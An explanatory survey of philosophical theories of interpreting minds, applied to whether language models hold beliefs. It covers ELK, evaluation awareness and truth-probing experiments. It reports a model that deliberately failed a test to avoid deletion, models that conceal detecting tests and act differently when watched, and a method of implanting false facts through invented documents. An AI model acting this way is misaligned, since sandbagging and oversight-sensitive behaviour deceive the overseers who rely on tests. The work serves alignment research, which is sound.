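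Williams's account also makes rationality depend on more than what goes on in a person's head. Suppose particles in an otherwise lifeless world came together by chance and formed an exact duplicate of Sally as she was when looking at a tomato. Pautz thinks the duplicate would have some reason to believe there was something round and red in front of her. Williams thinks her experiences give her no reasons, because nothing in her has the function of detecting anything, though he admits that he has to make an effort to resist the opposite view. McGinn, who thought that a brain in a vat could have false beliefs about round red things, would presumably side with Pautz.

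### Believing for the right reasons

Williamson had complained that rationality is too undemanding to settle what people are thinking about. In Siantonas's version of one of his cases, Sarah remembers an old acquaintance, Robbie, and thinks, "He had red hair," though she can't recall his name or when she last saw him. Since her memory is generally reliable, it is reasonable for her to trust it. But her belief might seem equally reasonable if "he" meant Bob, a red-haired stranger sitting in a café across the road, and only maximizing knowledge appears to rule Bob out.

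Siantonas thinks Williams can rule him out too. Memories of red hair normally come from having seen red hair. If a belief needs the right sort of origin to be fully rational, then Sarah's belief is much more rational when it is about Robbie.

In another case, Hardy, who has no interest in mathematics, mutters, "There are that many of them." There are twenty-one prime numbers between 100 and 200, and anyone who understands basic arithmetic has all the evidence needed to prove it. An interpreter who wanted Hardy to believe whatever his evidence supports would have some reason to think he meant this. But he didn't, because he couldn't work it out. Siantonas's solution is to distinguish having good reasons for a belief from believing it for those reasons, and to have interpreters maximize the second. For example, a crooked accountant who believes his figures add up only because he wants them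 to is irrational even if they do add up.

In the hardest of these cases, John is having a party, and there are two bean bags in the middle of his living room, one red and one blue. John is usually honest, but he falsely tells Suzy that a trick light is making one bag look red and that the one that looks blue is really red. Suzy listens politely and thinks no more about it. The next day she says, "There was that one, which was red and in the middle." She should have believed John, and if she had, she would have thought that the blue bag was red. So an interpreter who maximizes rationality may seem forced to say that she means the blue bag.

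Siantonas thinks she means the red one. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio defends a view on which Suzy even knows that it was red, although it was unreasonable of her to ignore John, because she couldn't easily have been wrong, unlike Jane in her cubicle. But Siantonas argues that Williams can also conclude that Suzy means the red bag. Suzy ignored John's warning on any interpretation, so the interpreter has to accept that she was irrational in that respect. Given that she was relying on her eyes, it was more rational for her to believe that the red bag was red than that the blue one was.

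### Siantonas on dispositions to know

Siantonas defended Williams against these objections but didn't adopt his theory. He thought Williams left too much open about what rationality requires, and that Williamson paid too little attention to people's habits of thought. He proposed instead that we should interpret a person in the way that makes her best disposed to know.

A traveller can find out about trains by reading the station's timetable boards or by listening to the staff chatting. The boards are sometimes wrong and the staff sometimes let slip something useful, but a person who relies on the boards will usually know more. If two interpretations differ only in which source the traveller trusts, Siantonas prefers the one on which the traveller trusts the boards, even if they are wrong today. He admits that it would be hard to turn this into a realistic puzzle, but the example shows how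 he can count a false belief in a person's favour while still treating knowledge as the goal.

The theory fits his verdict about the bean bags, because Suzy relied on her eyes, and looking at things is a very good way to learn what colour they are. The theory also seems to handle McGlynn's drug trial better than simple knowledge maximization does. Jane doesn't know that Helen has freckles, but her habit of believing what she sees usually gives her knowledge about the people in front of her.

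The difficulty is that Jane's habit can be described either as believing what she sees, which is generally wise, or as believing what she sees after taking a drug that she knows causes hallucinations, which is unwise. McGlynn had raised a similar worry about a referee's suggestion that what matters is whether a type of connection normally gives people knowledge. He asked how to choose the type, and he warned that the suggestion would be empty if "normal" cases were simply the ones in which people gain knowledge. Siantonas needs an independent reason to prefer the first description. Perhaps he could say that people acquire the general habit of trusting their eyes long before they take part in drug trials, so it explains more of what they believe.

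### Jackman's defence of truth

While others replaced truth, Jackman kept Wilson's principle of maximizing it, but only to settle what words mean. When a hiker suddenly meets a bear, we can work out what he believes and wants by imagining ourselves in his place, as Grandy recommended, but this doesn't tell us what "bear" means in his language.

Jackman provided an argument for the principle, which had lacked one. The argument starts from how people interpret themselves. A woman who asks herself whether she believes it is raining will think about the weather rather than her own mind, so she can't help regarding each of her present beliefs as true. If she discovers that two of them conflict, she keeps the one she is more firmly committed to and decides that the other was a mistake. However much she learned, she would keep interpreting her own words in the way that preserved her firmest commitments.

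Jackman then argues that to understand another person is to see the world as she sees it. But she is viewing the real world, and we may know things about it that she doesn't. So we should interpret her as she would interpret herself if she knew what we know. Since she would keep her firmest commitments, our interpretation should keep them too. This is Wilson's principle, except that it weighs the speaker's commitments by how firmly she holds them instead of counting them.

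This gives Jackman an answer to people who say that causal contact matters more than truth. Suppose most of what we believe about the Greek philosopher Thales turned out to be true of a hermit who had no connection with anyone who ever mentioned Thales. We wouldn't conclude that we had been talking about the hermit. Jackman says this is because we are all committed, usually without thinking about it, to the idea that names and memories have some causal link to the people they concern. We would give up many of our beliefs about Thales before we gave up this idea. Similarly, if we introduced Emanuel to Elsie and told him how well his opinions fitted her, he would presumably say that he had been talking about the other woman.

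The principle doesn't imply that people are right about everything, or even about most things. If seven of someone's fifteen beliefs about Aristotle are true of one man, and no more than six are true of anyone else, then other things being equal she means the first man, even though most of her beliefs about him are false.

One weakness of Jackman's view is that people may not have the settled dispositions it requires. For example, a child might call whales "fish" and then learn that they are mammals. If her teacher says, "So you were wrong," she will probably agree. If he says, "So you use 'fish' for anything that lives in the sea and has fins," she may agree with that instead. Jackman accepts that the strength of a commitment can vary with the situation, and that what someone means can vary with it. But it would be strange if what the child meant last week depended on which of these things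 her teacher later says.

### Where the standards still disagree

These views can be set beside the two older principles:

| View | What the interpreter maximizes | Whose standards count | How it treats a false but reasonable belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, in the truth-counting form | True beliefs | The interpreter's, about what is true | As a cost |
| Humanity | Likeness to our own pattern of thought | Ours | As acceptable if we would have made the same mistake |
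| Jackman | The truth of the subject's firmest commitments | The subject's own, if she were better informed | As a cost that depends on how firmly she holds it |
| Williamson | Knowledge | Those that knowledge really has to meet | As adding nothing |
| Williams | Substantive rationality | Those that rational thought really has to meet | As a point in favour |
| Siantonas | Dispositions to know | Those that knowledge really has to meet | As a point in favour if it comes from a good habit |

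Suppose Sally says, "Red balls turn upwards," and nothing else she has said or done shows whether she means all red balls or only the ones she has watched. If she means only the ones she has watched, her statement is true and she knows it. Anyone who maximizes truth or knowledge therefore has some reason to choose this cautious interpretation. Williams has a reason to choose the bolder one, because Sally would be sensible to look for a general explanation of what she had seen. Grandy would probably agree with him, since most of us would also have concluded that all red balls turn upwards.

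## 2021–2026: Which standard suits language models

Philosophers developed these standards mainly for interpreting human beings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently in the interpreter's own language, so an interpreter hardly needs to translate them. But they have had no childhood, most have no body, and what they write is an unreliable guide to what they believe, if they believe anything.

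### From predicting words to answering questions

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "The cat sat on the", it should give "mat" a much higher probability than "aardvark". Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain that the model turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. At each layer, the model updates each word's list with information from the words before it. To write a whole answer, the system picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

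Engineers first train a model on a huge amount of existing text, adjusting it to better predict the next word. For example, it learns to give "way" a higher probability after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" in the opening of *Anna Karenina*. In a second phase, called fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and engineers adjust it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones.

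Neither phase directly rewards a model for saying what it believes. If a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have picked up a common mistake from its training text, or a user may have asked it to play a quiz contestant who gets everything wrong. It may also be failing on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately failed the test to avoid being deleted. Even if the model writes "Canberra", it may be playing a contestant who knows the answer.

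An interpreter of a language model already knows what its sentences mean and has to work out which of them the model holds true, whereas Davidson's interpreter could usually tell which sentences Kurt held true before she knew what they meant.

### Who thinks models have beliefs

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage us to see language models as more like us than they are. By 2023 he was more willing to use such words. He and two colleagues suggested treating a chatbot as playing a character. We could then talk about the character's beliefs without supposing that the model has a mind like ours.

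Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that role play usually requires someone to play the role. An actor playing Macbeth believes that he is on a stage, not that he has killed a king. If a model is playing a helpful assistant, we can ask what the player believes. Shevlin suggests that models may be "minimal cognitive agents" that have something like beliefs to a limited degree.

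In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reach a similar conclusion from interpretationism. They ask whether attributing beliefs to a model gives accurate predictions, in a wide range of situations, without too much work. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is true of her, it may reply that she does research, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, we could explain this by the model's training and billions of internal numbers, but nobody could use that explanation to predict the next answer. It is much easier to predict the model's answers by supposing that it believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do.

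They also argue against the view that a model, like a library or a photocopier, only passes on what people have already written. If a user asks for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, a model might call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". No earlier writer used that name for him, yet it seems to refer to him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. So the example is some evidence that models have intentions, though a sceptic could deny that the name refers to anybody.

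Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. A model that writes software can break a task into steps, test its work and change its plan when something fails. But a user sets its goal, and it usually starts each session without any memory of the last. A small change in the wording of a question can also produce very different behaviour. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps a single agent wants to please every user and so often says things it doesn't believe.

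In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets aside the question of whether a language model has a mind. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. Programmers can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, which will affect the commands it uses. Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to a particular conversation, not to the model in general.

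In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. Lederman and Mahowald answer this well by pointing out that we can predict ELIZA's replies, including its mistakes, much better by treating it as a table of stock responses. Congdon also thinks that we must eventually decide whether models have real beliefs. Congdon may be right, but programmers can find out which commands a model will use before anyone decides this. They need a "suitable" scheme of interpretation, and Chalmers's definition doesn't specify whether that scheme should favour truth, likeness to us or coherence.

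### Counting a model's truths

There is a fair case for expecting models to have mostly true beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model will predict the next word of a physics textbook better if it represents some physics. Chalmers adds that fine-tuning usually rewards true answers. But training text also contains many falsehoods. Representing what astrologers say about Jupiter helps a model predict the next word of a horoscope, whether or not the astrologers are right.

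An interpreter who prefers to attribute true beliefs may also mistake luck for knowledge. In March 2025, Eric Schwitzgebel asked one of Anthropic's models which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Its answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. One reply began with iron, gave iron's atomic number as 27, then listed cobalt as number 27, and finally chose cobalt, the correct answer. Such an interpreter could count "cobalt" as what the model believed and dismiss the rest as slips. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel concludes more sensibly that the model had no settled belief about the matter.

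Suppose the model had said "iron" every time, however the question was worded, and had relied on that answer elsewhere. Chalmers thinks that a stable wrong answer suggests a false belief. An interpreter who wanted to avoid attributing one could say that the model was playing a role, or that it used "iron" to mean cobalt, but she would have no evidence for either. She could also attribute the false belief and treat the error as minor, but then her reason for attributing it would be the consistency of the model's answers.

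An interpreter can't count true beliefs about a person who doesn't exist. The model that we told about the fictional Lu may add that she teaches at Harvard, although we never said so. Lederman and Mahowald still find it useful to say that the model believes this, because we can then predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. If it put her office in Ohio and then in Peru, they would stop attributing the belief to it.

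A more serious difficulty is that the interpreter has to judge what is true. This is easy when the question is about capital cities, but people increasingly want to use models for questions they can't answer themselves. If a model disagrees with the interpreter because it knows more than she does, the principle of charity gives her a reason to explain the disagreement away.

### What it means to be in a model's place

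The principle of humanity looks more promising at first, because a model learns to write from things people have written. We can predict much of what it will say about Lu by asking what we would say after hearing that she was a professor. But this means imagining another person in the conversation, who has met professors and held books. The model has instead read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, and if it works only with text, it has never seen any of the things it read about.

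Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. A brilliant octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Then an islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus wouldn't understand the description, because it had never encountered the things the messages were about. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure, and suggest that it might guess what sort of world would produce such messages, as scientists guess at things too small to see.

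We can't settle this by imagining ourselves in the octopus's place, because we would bring our memories of wood, stones and throwing things with us. Many recent models also work with images, so they are not as cut off as the octopus, but training on pictures is still very unlike growing up among things one can handle.

Models can also make mistakes that no person would make. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers changed part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter who relied on her own way of thinking might decide that one of these answers was insincere. Henderson's approach would be better. He wanted interpreters to use research on a subject's errors, even errors they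 can't imagine making themselves.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary case in which both charity and humanity could mislead an interpreter. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a possible plan. People say which of the predicted videos look good, and the system uses their judgements to choose a plan.

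Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture of it, so that the video looks normal. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without somehow representing the theft. How can we get it to report that information?

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions. We can train the reporter only on cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The direct translator locates the diamond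 and reports which of these descriptions fits. The "human simulator" predicts what a person who watched the video would conclude.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and the thief leaves with nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No |
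| The thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect false picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, so training on them doesn't favour either reporter. Nobody can label the third, which is the case we care about. If people sometimes label the easier cases wrongly, training will favour the human simulator, which copies their mistakes. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan could evade those too.

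Someone interpreting the predictor sees the diamond on the screen and believes it is safe. She will conclude that the predictor believes this too, whether she prefers interpretations on which it agrees with her or asks what she would believe on seeing the video. Either way, she will attribute to the predictor the belief that the human simulator would report, although the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone.

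Grandy could fairly object that the person watching the video should ask what she would believe if she also had the predictor's information about the plan. This is a better question, but she can't answer it by imagination because she can't follow the plan. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as giving the answers a person *should* believe, and the human simulator as giving the answers a person *would* believe. Lewis hardly needed to separate the two, because he and Karl could reason about the same sort of evidence.

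Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a language model that always says whatever its questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks whether the model is being completely honest, it says yes.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the main difficulty as learning how to match an AI's model of the world with a human's. A follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to avoid some of this translation by checking whether a prediction that the diamond will appear on the screen arises in the same way as in ordinary, safe cases. A difference would be a reason to distrust the picture, even if nobody could say what the system believed.

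### Coherence without likeness

If neither agreement nor likeness to us is a reliable guide, an interpreter can look for beliefs that fit together and explain what the system does. Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and feel in certain ways, whatever mechanism produces those dispositions. He imagines an alien whose brain is completely different from ours. It recoils in horror at an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

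Since he thinks that real belief also involves conscious experience, which machines may lack, he uses the word "belief*" for the rest. Roughly, a model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it

- says so consistently when asked,
- relies on it when answering related questions,
- rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- draws the obvious conclusions from it, and
- keeps doing these things unless it receives evidence against it.

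Nothing on the list requires the belief to be true or to be one we would share, so the list works well for honest mistakes. Suppose a robot that helps nurses has left some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. The robot goes back to the drawer, tells people the pills are there, and asks whether anyone has moved them. We can explain all this by saying it thought the pills were still in the drawer.

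By the list, Blockhead, the machine that finds all its answers in an enormous table, would also have many beliefs*. Schwitzgebel points out that on purely behavioural views, even a creature made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved exactly like a believer. Williams would reject this result because he thinks an interpretation has to fit how a thinker works inside.

Role play is a more practical problem for interpreters, because a model playing a flat-earther may defend the view with perfect consistency. They therefore have to consider what the model says outside the role. If it correctly plans a round-the-world flight as soon as the user ends the game, the best explanation of the whole conversation is that it was pretending.

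Coherence also leaves the interpreter with too many possible desires. Lewis could rule out the man who wanted a saucer of mud because such a basic craving would be unintelligible in a human being. But engineers could train a model to seek out mud. An interpreter therefore can't assume that a model wants the sorts of things people want, and has to look at what its training rewarded. Even that may not be enough, because if engineers reward answers that seem correct to the raters, a model that wants to be right and a model that wants to seem right will get the same rewards whenever the raters know the answer.

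Chalmers accepts that the psychology of AI systems may be very unlike ours. But he expects them at least to do what they believe will get them what they want, because he thinks this is part of what believing and wanting are. This requirement is weak, since a model that wants to be right and one that wants to seem right both meet it.

### Looking inside the model

To separate such cases, Chalmers recommends "computational interpretation". The interpreter works out a system's beliefs and goals from facts about how it computes, including its structure, internal activity and training history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis admitted that nobody could interpret Karl from all the physical facts in real life, because nobody could know so much about his brain, but engineers can record nearly everything that happens inside a language model.

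Chalmers would like a program that logs a system's attitudes. For a system playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. Finding out which concepts are active isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an order to kill people or an order not to. If a model represents a war, we also need to know whether the model thinks the war has started or wants it to start.

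Chalmers would work out what an internal state represents from what normally causes it and what it does. If a pattern of activity appears when the input is about cats, and strengthening it makes the model talk about cats, it probably represents cats. He admits that nobody has a complete theory of this kind. Researchers often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. But to train a probe for truth, researchers usually need to know which sentences are true, so the interpreter's ignorance is again a problem.

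Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that researchers should begin with what models do in many different situations. They point out that a probe meant to detect what a model takes to be true might instead detect what experts widely believe, since the two nearly always coincide. A list of features that a belief should have, such as the one Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024, may not settle the matter either, because the features might also fit acceptance, which is treating something as true for a practical purpose. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, without believing it. To tell the difference, we would change the evidence and see whether she changed her mind, then change the stakes and see whether she acted as before.

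Friedman and Duede borrow two examples from neuroscience. The first is that nobody would discover that birds fly by studying an ostrich feather on its own. In the second, researchers studying how electric fish sense their surroundings at first applied electrical signals to the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such broad signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

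Watching a model can reveal equally important facts. Friedman and Duede describe a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views and observed their choices. For example, they asked about banning single-use plastics and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. The models' stated views and choices often changed after they argued or read about the subject. A researcher who examined a model only at the start of a conversation could easily attribute to it a belief it wouldn't have an hour later.

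The disagreement is partly about where to start. Friedman and Duede don't want researchers to stop looking inside models, and Chalmers already uses the effects of an internal state on behaviour to decide what it represents. Friedman and Duede's advice to start with behaviour seems right for most questions, since a researcher who doesn't know what a model does is unlikely to know what to look for inside it. But the diamond case is an exception, because the two reporters give the same answers in every case that people can check, so testing them on more of those cases won't reveal which one we have.

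### Models that suspect a test

Behaviour is also less informative if it changes when someone is watching. Friedman and Duede mention this possibility, and it is now a practical problem. According to IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72%) but disclosed it more often (11%).

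Suppose a model has a chance to take a forbidden shortcut, and gives credence p to the hypothesis that this is a test. Taking the shortcut is worth 10 to it if nobody is testing and −10 if somebody is, while doing nothing is worth 0. The expected utility of taking the shortcut is

EU = 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

If p is 0.9, the expected utility is −8, so the model doesn't take the shortcut. A model that has no wish to take forbidden shortcuts doesn't take it either. An interpreter who sees only this behaviour can't tell whether the model has good aims, or has bad aims and thinks someone is watching, just as she couldn't tell from the cup Karl picked up whether he wanted coffee or mud.

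She could tell them apart by lowering p. At 0.1, the expected utility rises to 8, and only the model that wants the shortcut will take it. One way to lower p is to make the test more realistic, though a capable model may still recognise it. Another is to alter the model's internal activity so that it is less aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness made models do more covert harm and adding it made them do less.

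## 2022–2026: Experiments that look for beliefs in language models

Even an interpreter who can see everything that happens inside a language model has to decide which of its internal patterns, if any, are beliefs. Since 2022, researchers have tried to find beliefs by training probes. They have to choose what to train a probe to do, and this choice serves as their standard of interpretation, like the standards philosophers have proposed. Some researchers have trained probes to classify true sentences as true, and others have trained them to give consistent answers, whether or not the answers are true.

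### Probes trained on true and false sentences

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true. Examples included the statements that scandium has the atomic number 21 and that the hyena lives in fresh water. They gave the statements to a language model, recorded some of the numbers it computed while processing each one, and trained a probe to classify each statement as true or false from those numbers alone. They trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had learned something more general than facts about animals or cities.

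This training applies the principle of charity in its truth-counting form. It picks the pattern that, if treated as the model's beliefs, would make the model right most often, as far as the researchers can judge.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model. Their probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly. When they tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They trained new probes on the positive versions of the same statements, along with 550 negated statements about companies, but these got only 53% to 60% right. The probes had apparently learned something that goes with truth only in positive sentences. For instance, a probe that detected whether the words in a sentence belonged together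 would classify both "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation as true.

Some of this trouble depends on which layers of a model researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual sentences at different layers. In some early layers, the probes got negated sentences almost perfectly backwards, but in the middle layers they classified them well. Levinstein and Herrmann had probed only the last few layers.

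Their other objection is harder to answer. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, so a probe may detect what people widely believe instead of what is true, as Friedman and Duede also warned, and it might even score better that way. For example, the data included the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. Labelling it as true would reward the probe for agreeing with popular opinion, much as wrong labels favoured the human simulator in the diamond case.

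### Probes trained on consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried to avoid using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave a model each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded its internal activity each time. They also removed from the recordings the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No".

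The probe then gives each text a probability of being true. If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for that question is

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average loss over all the questions. The first term of the loss penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises a lack of confidence, since one probability should be close to 0.

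Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3. The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the second is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. Here is how that compares with other answers to the same question:

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
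| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The second and third rows show why the method needs both terms. The consistency term alone would allow a probe that always outputs 0.5, which is uninformative, and the confidence term alone would allow one that assigns a low probability to both answers, which is inconsistent.

The last two rows have the same loss, although they give opposite answers on whether cats are mammals. The method can sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true, just as nobody could tell from Kurt's "Es regnet" alone whether he always got the weather backwards. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also suggested that sentences containing "and" could in principle show which group is true. This makes sense, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout makes "and" behave like "or".

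The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions. Across the five models that had not already trained on most of the questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on labelled answers. In another test, the researchers put some wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. An interpreter would hope for this result from a method that finds out what a model takes to be true even when it says something else.

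Levinstein and Herrmann had less success with simple sentences and their negations. Their probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and 50% is the lowest possible score when researchers choose the better labelling. Most of the probes had only learned to recognise negation. In the last layer, a typical probe gave positive sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. These answers were almost perfectly consistent but unrelated to whether the sentences were true.

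### Finding Alice's opinion instead

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this could happen with any feature that divides questions into two groups. For example, a probe could set p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 if a question mentions an animal, and p₊ to 0 and p₋ to 1 if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, although the probe would only be detecting mentions of animals.

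The proof shows that such probes can exist but doesn't show that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They wrote prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. With these words added, contrast-consistent search did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts by which word they contained.

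In a more realistic version, the prompt included Alice's opinion of the review, positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. A probe trained on labelled reviews still worked well, so the model represented whether the review was positive, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected only whether the word Alice used matched the proposed answer, rather than her opinion as such.

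That explanation doesn't fit their next experiment so easily. Alice first classified example texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. The model then read a text she hadn't classified. When this text was about a company, almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given.

Logical consistency can help an interpreter recognise a set of beliefs, but it can't show whose beliefs they are. Contrast-consistent search tests only one kind of consistency, so a defender of coherence could suggest that probes might find the model's beliefs if they also had to treat "and", "or" and "if" correctly. This would rule out some features that aren't the model's beliefs, such as those that detect animals or negation. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the beliefs of a simulated person would pass these tests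 too. Representing what political parties and religions believe is as useful to a model as representing what astrologers say, and many of these political and religious beliefs are fairly coherent.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, concluded that neither kind of training was enough by itself. They proposed that an internal representation is more like a belief the better it meets four criteria:

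- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about questions that the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence:** it works for combinations of sentences, respects logic, and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- **Use:** the model uses it, in the way that people use beliefs, to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might be a better criterion than accuracy on purely philosophical grounds, because engineers control what a model reads and could trick it into having terrible beliefs. They note that Lewis's version of charity is closer to reasonableness, while their own criterion is closer to Davidson's. They chose accuracy partly because it is easier to test, since it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet.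 They also think that we attribute beliefs to models largely to explain their success, and that true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones do.

Researchers have good reasons to start with questions that the model should get right. An interpreter who learns what "Es regnet" means on wet mornings can then recognise that a man is wrong when he says it after mistaking condensation on the window for rain. Similarly, a probe that works on settled questions may reveal false beliefs about other things. But accuracy on settled questions doesn't show whether a probe detects "true" or "true and commonly believed", because the two coincide there. Researchers usually can't label the questions that would separate them.

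If a probe read beliefs uniformly, in the same way everywhere, researchers could trust it on questions without known answers. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on several kinds of truth, including truths about definitions, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but failed on some kinds of lying, such as sycophantic lying, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on all of them. So models seem to have a general signal for truth as well as narrower ones, but researchers had to include labelled examples of the lies they wanted to detect in order to find the general signal.

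Levinstein and Herrmann had used a story about a man who forecasts share prices to explain why information in a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it. The man's uncle is always wrong, so the man predicts the opposite of whatever his uncle says and is always right. His forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they aren't his uncle's beliefs, because his uncle buys shares according to his own bad predictions. A probe may similarly extract accurate information that the model never uses as a belief.

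Researchers can test whether a model uses its representation of a sentence's truth by changing the representation and observing how the model behaves. If they change it from "true" to "false" for the sentence "Umbrellas help keep people dry", a model that relies on it should start giving worse advice about rain. The effect is harder to predict when the model's goals are unknown, because true beliefs can help a model either inform people or deceive them.

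### Models that learned to bake at the wrong temperature

An interpreter who looks for true beliefs will miss a false one that researchers have deliberately given a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, most of them in a version of Meta's Llama model. One was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Others ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

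Researchers compared three ways to implant a false fact in a language model. The first was to state the false fact in the model's instructions, and the second was to edit the parts of the model that seemed to store the true one. The third, synthetic document finetuning, was to train the model further on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated the false fact as true.

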